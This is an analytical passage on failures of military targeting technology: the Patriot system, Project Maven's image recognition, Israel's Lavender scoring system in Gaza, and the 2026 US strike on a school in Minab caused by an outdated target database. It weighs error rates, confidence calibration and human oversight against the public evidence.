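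By 2017 instructors were including incidents like those of 2003 in training and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought that perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But courses were not much longer, crews still moved on before they became really proficient, and tests of new software still produced similar incidents.

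Other air-defence systems have also shot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait, 2026

Friendly fire brought down three more US aircraft, all F-15Es, over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war on Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks by aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that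 the Congressional Research Service also listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire.

"Air defences" can mean fighter aircraft as well as missile batteries, and CENTCOM didn't specify which. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but offered no direct evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* had already quoted unnamed people familiar with the incident as saying that ground-based fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, cited three unnamed sources who attributed the shootdowns to a single F/A-18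 that fired three missiles.

If those sources are right, the Patriot's classification software played no part in the losses. A pilot may have misjudged what he saw, or acted on a wrong identification from a radar or a controller. CENTCOM declined to comment on the suspected role of the Kuwaiti aircraft while the investigation continued.

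## Image recognition in an Air Force test and in Project Maven

The Patriot's designers wrote down how its computer should tell a missile from an aircraft, so investigators could read the criteria and see that they were too broad. An image-recognition model instead derives its criteria from example pictures and stores them as millions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Such a model can do well on familiar pictures and badly on slightly different ones, while the confidence scores on the user's screen hardly change. The US Air Force saw this happen in a test that it disclosed in 2021. By then, US forces had been using image recognition in real operations under Project Maven for four years.

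### How a model learns to recognise objects

Developers start with many pictures in which people have labelled the objects, for example by drawing a box around each truck. A computer stores each picture as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. The model multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds the results. It repeats this through many layers to produce a score for each class of object. At first the scores are meaningless. After each batch of pictures, the training program compares the scores with the labels and slightly adjusts the weights so that the correct label would have scored higher. After enough adjustments, the model usually labels new pictures correctly, provided they resemble the ones in training.

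Training keeps any pattern that helps on the training data, whether or not it will hold elsewhere. If most pictures of missile launchers show them from the side, the model may rely mainly on the outline of a raised tube, which is not visible from overhead. A new season, landscape or sensor can cause the same kind of distribution shift.

Many models turn their scores into confidence with a formula called softmax. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, the stated confidence in that class is

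$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a model has two classes, launcher and truck. A clear, familiar picture gets scores of 7.2 and 5.0, which makes the confidence in "launcher" 90%. A strange picture that matches neither class gets −5.0 and −7.2. The difference is still 2.2, so the confidence is still 90%. The formula doesn't measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training set.

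A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Engineers can check this on labelled pictures and correct the scores, but the correction may not hold for other kinds of pictures.

### The Air Force test

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an Air Force test of an experimental targeting program. The news site Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor angled toward the ground. When it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, pointed almost straight down, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence was 90%.

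Anyone who trusted that score would have expected about 100 errors in 1,000 identifications, but would have got about 750. Hiding identifications below a set confidence level, the usual way to reduce false alarms, would probably have removed few of these errors.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so Simpson's account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. He also didn't say how many pictures the test used, or how many of the errors were missed missiles and how many were false alarms. The 25% figure therefore illustrates the problem well but is a poor measurement of it. Military Times later described it as accuracy in "real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test.

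The testers could find the error because they knew the right answers. In a war, the same program could have kept producing 90% scores, and nothing on the screen would have looked wrong until somebody checked the targets by other means.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That explains the program's low accuracy better than its high confidence. A program that reported 25% confidence on the new pictures would have been just as inaccurate but much less dangerous, because operators would have known to ignore it.

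More varied data would improve accuracy, but militaries struggle to get it because Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures generated from real ones, but these help only if the developers have anticipated the conditions in which the program will be used.

### Accuracy in the field

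The Air Force test is now five years old and involved only an experimental program. US forces do use Maven. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the software, and that its accuracy can also drop below 30% in desert like that of western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

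These data are at least two years old, so current models may well do better. The figures also omit stated confidence, so they don't show whether Maven's users got the same false assurance as in the Air Force test.

People can correct a shift quickly once they notice it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, explained in an interview that its models weren't adapted to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). US staff collected more satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The misses were probably easy to spot in this case, since people around the world knew the tanks were there.

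### Maven's first deployments

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 to search drone video for objects. Its chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed minimally tested software into live wars. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that he saw this as the only way to improve the software and teach troops to trust it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

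Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because "if it went wrong, it wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". That makes sense for a trial, but few people are likely to look for mistakes where mistakes cause little trouble.

Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the footage they processed there should have been fairly similar to their training data. The software still worked badly. It assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked everything in view. The special operators disconnected it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes Manson's remark that "it may as well have been in a closet".

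A specialist in drone video then joined the analysts and persuaded them to try again. During a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, which won over some doubters. More than half of its detections were still wrong, but Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

The flicker was the kind of fault people react to quickly, because it annoyed everyone who looked at the screen. A steady box with the wrong label would have bothered them less, so it would have been harder to discover.

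### The strike near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, at Barisha in north-western Syria. Most of the surveillance covered the compound itself. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

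Three men were in a van on the road. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm. Barakat says that they worked at an olive press and that the cousins were driving him home.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the timeline in the Pentagon's confidential 2020 report. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where they had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, with US soldiers 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit the van when it kept moving. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react. The men fled the van,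 and US forces fired on them again.

A Central Command (CENTCOM) spokesman defended the attack in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), saying that the van had accelerated after the warning shots and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. CENTCOM classified them as enemy combatants, although they had not opened fire and investigators had found no evidence of weapons. The investigators never spoke to Barakat. An analyst had recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as combatants, but CENTCOM later found no record that anyone had written one.

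The Pentagon opened another review after NPR's reporting. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi* (2024) reports that CENTCOM promised a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results.

On the public evidence, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and people decided, in the dark and within about a minute, that it was hostile, so this was not a machine error. The software apparently drew their attention to a van that they might otherwise have noticed later or not at all, and nobody can say what would have happened then. The account of Maven's role rests on Manson's and Shabibi's reporting, because NPR's accounts of the Pentagon's report describe troops watching the van and don't mention software.

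Maven's role became public only in 2026, more than six years after the strike. Until then, Barakat's lawyers and outside investigators had no reason to ask what the software had displayed, for example, whether it had labelled the van as anything more than a vehicle.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether Maven made attacks more or less accurate. In an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi tried to answer that question by comparing the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and minimum civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Bot Mutiny adds that the share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

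The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Only those 19 could be evidence that target identification got worse, though Maven may also have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

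The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also weak evidence that the underlying risk increased. The share went from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With numbers this small, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk had stayed the same.

The biggest obstacle is that Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, reportedly in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived (The Intercept, 2020). Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. An Amnesty report covered by The Intercept (2019) linked the looser rules to fatal misidentifications, though the US Africa Command rejected all of its findings. It is unclear how far practice changed. Airwars reported at the time that the command's head, General Thomas Waldhauser, said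 he would keep the old criteria.

The comparison is also less clear because the "before" period includes about nine months under the new rules, and the "after" period includes the time when operators had unplugged Maven.

It is also uncertain whether US forces carried out every strike in the count. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from actions that US forces declared or probably carried out. Shabibi's comparison gives a minimum of 104 for four years alone, probably because it covers all alleged strikes, including some with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

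The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of a reduction in harm. They can't show that Maven increased harm or rule out that more civilians would have died without it. A proper test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the number of Maven-assisted strikes is classified.

### The military's case for Maven

Maven's supporters argue that people do the job badly unaided. Before Maven, five people might watch a single drone feed all day and still miss a great deal. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, describes a video in which a person took 40 seconds to notice a man and Maven took less than one. Cukor wanted to reduce the mistakes in which US forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops. One member of the team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident, told Manson: "The machine can't be worse than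 a human." Another argued that Maven could have prevented the 2021 Kabul drone strike, which killed ten civilians and which US forces carried out without its help.

The Pentagon's own figures of 60% and 84% contradict that last claim, at least for recognising objects. A better argument is that software and people miss different things, so a person who checks the software's detections should do better than either alone. This is plausible, and the person in the bushes is a real example, but it depends on the person having time to check. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had since raised it to 5,000. One officer described rapidly approving Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At Barisha, the question was who the men in the van were, which better object recognition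 wouldn't have settled.

Some people also told Manson that systems like Maven could make the military more accountable, because they tag every piece of data, which investigators can trace afterward. The record so far is discouraging. In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described.

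Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says that none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. The military can therefore investigate a wrongful strike, admit it and send the family a letter of condolence without anyone checking whether the software was at fault.

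## The Lavender system in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military program that, according to intelligence officers who used it, scored almost everyone in the Gaza Strip on how likely they were to be a militant. The officers say the army tested it early in the war that began in October 2023, found that about one in ten of the people it listed were not militants, and then relied on the list with hardly any further checks. If they are right, this differs from the clock problem at Dhahran because the people in charge knew about the errors before they relied on the system. The Israeli military denies most of this account.

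This account comes mainly from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Its sources are six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to find targets. The war followed an attack on southern Israel in which militants led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240.

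### How the scores work

In earlier wars, Israeli officers vetted each person by hand before he became a target. They cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and found out where he lived and when he was at home. This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, the officers said, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

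Lavender identified suspected militants by their similarity to known ones. Its developers gave it information on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The program learned which characteristics these people shared, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of what might raise a score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often.

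A score puts someone on a list only after somebody sets a threshold. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the unit's AI centre said of such a system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." According to B., a senior officer who used Lavender, the list peaked at 37,000 people, but the number changed all the time because it depended on "where you set the bar". The 37,000 figure was therefore the number of people above a threshold that officers could change, not a count of Hamas fighters.

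A related program, the Gospel, marked buildings rather than people. Another, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family's home, where the army could then bomb him.

### How civilians got onto the list

A model trained on labelled examples also learns the labellers' mistakes. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Training on such examples would teach the program to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of belonging to an armed group. It would then give high scores to other rescue workers and to civilians who communicate in a similar way.

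Good labels don't help if the system identifies the wrong person. Lavender detected operatives through their phones, according to Time Out's review of a 2026 documentary featuring one of the system's designers. If a militant gives his phone to his son, his score can stay with the phone. B. said that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Other officers mentioned errors involving militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

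The war probably made such errors more common, since people lost their phones or passed them on. If Lavender used features like those in the book, ordinary families would also have begun to look more suspicious, because people who flee bombing move house and replace lost phones. This would be distribution shift, and the strikes that relied on Lavender's scores would have helped cause it.

Lowering the threshold adds errors even if nothing else about the system changes. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, because commanders kept shouting for more. In a hypothetical example, a strict threshold produces a list of 20,000 people, 10% of whom are civilians. Officers then lower it and add 17,000 people with weaker scores, 30% of whom are civilians. The list now has 37,000 names, including 7,100 civilians, and the error rate has risen from 10% to about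 19%.

### The sample behind the 10%

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged the selections correct about 90% of the time. The officers said that the army then approved sweeping use of the list, and that they had to treat Lavender's choices essentially as orders, with no duty to examine the raw intelligence behind them.

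Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but a sample this small leaves some uncertainty. If staff had checked 300 names and found 30 errors, for example, the true rate could plausibly have been between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

The definition used in the check matters more than the sample size. Abraham describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. B. understood the 10% as people who weren't in the military wing. If the staff who checked the names used the term as loosely as the team that trained the program, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification, and more than 10% of the people on the list were civilians.

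The result also applied only to the threshold in use that day and to conditions two weeks into the war. It didn't cover names that officers added later by lowering the threshold, or phones that changed hands afterward.

As in the hypothetical town of 10,000, the 3,700 errors were a small share of the whole population, fewer than two for every thousand Gaza residents. The risk was much higher for adult men, because women and children made up most of the population but few of the names.

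### Twenty seconds

B. spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, and processed dozens of people a day. The only identity check was whether the target was a man, which an officer could usually tell from the voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds per person, one officer working eight hours a day could get through all 37,000 names in 26 days.

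This check was poorly suited to catching the most common error. It would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one given to his son or brother. A tally of rejected names could still have given the army a rough idea of whether the list was getting worse, because officers would have heard more women's voices if more phones were changing hands.

Junior officers could also greatly widen the consequences of an error. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen.

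### An error rate that the army accepted

According to the officers, the army knew Lavender's error rate and decided that the risk was worth taking. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. Nobody could make that decision about the Patriot's clock before February 1991, because the fault was unknown. The army had noticed and reported Lavender's errors before it gave sweeping approval, but nobody intended to fix them, so that part of the discovery delay had no end.

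Two officers defended this. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to live with the margin of error. The other, B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". B.'s argument is serious because grief and anger do distort judgment, but it needs a comparison with the error rate of officers working by hand, and B. gave none. B. also compared the machine with a soldier acting alone, although the method Lavender replaced required officers to cross-check their evidence.

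The officers knew the error rate but not which names were wrong. The 3,700 mistakes were still undiscovered, and each could have been found only by looking more closely at that person. Accepting a 10% error rate in October also doesn't mean accepting whatever the rate becomes by December. A factory that tolerates some defective parts keeps taking samples because otherwise it can't know whether it is still within its limit.

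Battle damage assessment could have provided such a sample, but Abraham reports that the army dropped it for low-ranking targets marked by AI. If the error rate had then doubled to 20%, the officers would have seen nothing unusual, because the list would have been just as long, the voices would still have been male and the houses would still have collapsed. With verified outcomes for 1,000 strikes, they would have found about 200 wrongly listed people instead of the expected 100, and far fewer outcomes might have been enough to show the change.

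An assessment that only confirmed the listed man's death would not have revealed a mistaken identification, because someone would still have had to check who he was. It would have been quicker, and better for the people on the list, to repeat the original check on a few hundred new names every week, before anyone bombed those people. B. said officers made checks at first, but at some point simply relied on the automatic system.

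### People listed and people killed

The 37,000 people were potential targets, and the army didn't attack all of them, so it would be wrong to conclude that Lavender's errors killed 3,700 people. The army never located some of them. It reportedly spared junior militants who lived in high-rise buildings because it didn't want to use expensive precision bombs on them. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that in many cases the army bombed a house when the target wasn't there.

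Many of the dead were never on any list. Officers said that the army attacked junior militants at home with unguided bombs that brought down the whole house, and that it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each of these militants. According to United Nations figures, 6,120 people from 1,340 families were killed in the first month.

The published totals don't show how many people died because Lavender had listed someone. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recalls the army saying that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, but that figure isn't limited to people on Lavender's list. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000 in January 2026, after routinely disputing the ministry's figures during the fighting.

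An officer called A. gave an example that helps to separate error from policy: a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Imagine 1,000 strikes on such houses, in which everyone dies and 10% of the listed men are in fact civilians:

| | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed man is a militant | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Listed man is a civilian | 100 | 0 | 1,100 |
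| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 10,100 |

Only 11% of the civilian deaths in this example come from strikes on wrongly listed men. The rest come from the decision to bomb militants in their homes, and a perfect list would not have prevented those deaths. This supports Ben Daniel's argument that machine mistakes did less harm than AI producing targets faster than anyone could judge them. Abraham and Szor go further and conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. If so, a more accurate Lavender would have mattered even less.

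### The military's account

In a 2024 statement to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

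The IDF also said that it assessed the military advantage and the expected civilian harm separately for each target, and never approved strikes by category. It said that commanders judged whether the harm was proportionate from what they knew beforehand, not from the results. It said that unguided bombs were standard weapons in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculated the release point to drop them precisely, and that most of its munitions were guided. It also said that it reviewed targets before strikes and chose weapons with nearby civilians in mind. It "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians and using them as human shields, and said that it investigated exceptional incidents.

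Parts of the army's account are compatible with the officers'. A directive can require an independent examination while an overworked officer spends 20 seconds on it, and a database can hold scores. In both accounts, people formally approved the strikes. The officers agreed that Hamas operated among civilians, but said the army often chose to strike militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

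The military's denial that it attempts prediction is much harder to accept. In the 2023 lecture, the colonel who headed Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The lecture shows that the military had built the kind of tool it says it doesn't use, although the colonel stressed that people made the final decisions, and the lecture didn't cover the later war.

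The point about hindsight is legally reasonable, since a commander can only act on what is known at the time. But it doesn't justify skipping the assessment afterward, because the army can't learn whether its list is accurate without looking at results.

### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026, Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. One had helped develop Lavender and admitted to having been "uncomfortable", according to The National (2026). Another said that 20 civilian deaths "became a benchmark" for an attack, which matches the upper figure from 2024.

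The film provides more witnesses, but it isn't independent confirmation. Abraham worked on both investigations, and the directors say some of the testimony appeared in their earlier articles, so some of the 24 witnesses may also have spoken in 2024.

*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) sets out the seven points of the IDF's 1 October reply. The IDF now used the name Lavender and described the system as "a database that assists intelligence analysts", not a database of targets approved for attack. It said that AI had never independently selected targets. It also said that its directives distinguished clearly between fighters and civilians, and had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. Contrary to one interviewee's claim, the IDF said it had never approved a strike expected to kill anything close to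 500 civilians. It added that soldiers were not allowed to treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard the people who stayed behind.

In its seventh point, the IDF said that it does assess the aftermath of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and that these assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. This contradicts a general claim that the military ignored results, but not necessarily the narrower claim that it stopped checking strikes on junior militants. It could have reviewed hundreds of incidents and still left most of those strikes unexamined.

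The IDF also objected that the interviewees knew only the early intelligence stages of a much longer process. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports two more IDF complaints: the filmmakers left out the legal advisers and commanders who review strikes, and they never asked the IDF for a response before release. The first objection has some force on civilian casualty limits and damage assessment, where other offices may have done work that an intelligence officer never saw. It is weak on the accuracy of the list because, by the IDF's own account, intelligence officers identify targets, so they should know how carefully they did it.

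Other researchers have criticised the systems without settling the factual dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis finding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Nearly nine months into the war, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out that nobody could fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gave access to its systems. The seven points of 2026 don't include an error rate, a sample size or a record of how long analysts spent on each person.

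International Cinephile Society's *Venice 2026 review* (2026) reports that an officer in the film puts Lavender's error rate at about 15%, not 10%. This may bear on whether the error rate rose, but the officer may have meant a later check, a lower threshold or just a rough impression, and a film review is weak evidence for the figure. On a list of 37,000 people, the difference would be another 1,850 wrongly listed.

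## The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the south of the country. At least 157 people died, 123 of them children. US forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on the same block, and their target data listed the school building as military.

The officers who used Lavender knew roughly how many names on their list were wrong, but not which ones. At Minab, an American analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the attack, but the entry in the target database did not change. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so the public evidence is mainly satellite images and statements from anonymous officials.

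### From naval base to school

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) uses satellite images to date most of the changes at the site. The main sources for the American records are a reconstruction by the news agency AP and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting in the Los Angeles Times.

| Date | At the site | In US records |
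|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the naval compound | Probably listed as military, correctly |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall and separate entrances divide it from the base | No change |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | No change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 2019 to 2026 | More walls go up in 2022, around a clinic next to the school | Staff review the entry several times and leave it alone |
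| 28 February 2026 | Missiles destroy the school | Still listed as military |

Nobody has publicly established when the entry became wrong. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school and that they didn't know exactly when the school opened. A wall alone doesn't prove civilian use, but the newspaper's images also showed that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink.

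If the entry was wrong by early 2016, it had gone uncorrected for ten years when the missiles struck. It took about three years for someone to notice the error, and for nearly seven more the report did not reach anyone who would change the database. Reporting the Patriot's clock error took three weeks at most.

The later reviews are harder to understand than the original entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst had raised concerns. According to The Decoder, the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, and the reviewers either overlooked these changes or didn't compare the images with older ones. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*,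 points out that without such a comparison they would have had little reason to doubt the classification.

The content of the entry is uncertain. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but couldn't say whether US forces had mistaken the school for it. The Decoder describes the entry as a naval facility. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a blog post about the strike, guesses that one record covered the whole compound, in which case these accounts could all be partly true. If so, correcting the entry would have meant splitting it in two, which is more work than changing a label and easier to put off.

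### Why the analyst's note never reached the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person who explained the process to The Washington Post said that in this case responsibility probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), but could not say which.

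The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The analyst recorded the changes at Minab in a separate digital tool, so somebody would have had to copy the note into MIDB by hand, and nobody did. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. A US official told AP that the discovery "was not sufficiently made known" to other staffs and agencies, and that the people who developed the targets didn't know the building was a school.

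The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with an automated system called the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). MARS should reduce the dependence on manual entry, but the changeover is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which had investigated the Patriot's clock under an earlier name, reported long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old.

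Automation alone would not have saved the school. MARS could have picked up the analyst's note only if it had been linked to the tool where the analyst wrote it. Without that link, it would have passed on the old classification faster.

The New York Times reports that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy. The entry for a minor naval building could therefore go unexamined for a long time, until President Donald Trump made the navy one of the main targets of the war.

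### The warnings before the attack

According to 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese summary of a CNN report, the target data in both MIDB and MARS carried a general warning that users had to update information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings, and two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason.

Pentagon leaders pressed for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts couldn't update everything, so they started with what they called high-level targets, mainly missile launchers and aircraft, which can move and could threaten US forces directly. Many low-level targets kept their old data, which for some, including the school, was about a decade old. But an image from December 2025 apparently showed a good number of people playing in the school yard.

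It made sense to start with the launchers, but much less sense to attack the low-level targets anyway. A naval building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade would still have been there a week later, so CENTCOM could have left it off the first day's list with little military disadvantage. If checking a fixed target against a current image takes two hours, 50 analysts could check a thousand in a 40-hour week.

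The warnings applied to Iranian targets generally and didn't mention that a school was on the list. People who see the same alert on entry after entry soon learn to click past it. But this alert included an instruction to obtain a recent image, which would have shown the playground and exposed the mistake.

Several other checks could have caught the error:

- Officers at CENTCOM are responsible for verifying what the DIA sends them. When the data are old, intelligence officers should use newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with satellite pictures. The New York Times notes that in the first days of a war this sometimes doesn't happen.
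- Target vetting is an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.
- Reviewers normally look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked.
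- The no-strike list should have protected the school. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on it stopped when Hegseth cut Bryant's office.

Every check except the no-strike list depended on someone looking at a current picture of the site or suspecting that the old one was wrong. These checks were less independent than they seem, because a reviewer who trusts the entry has no reason to order the comparison that would disprove it.

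### The attack and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many parents had not yet arrived when the first missile hit.

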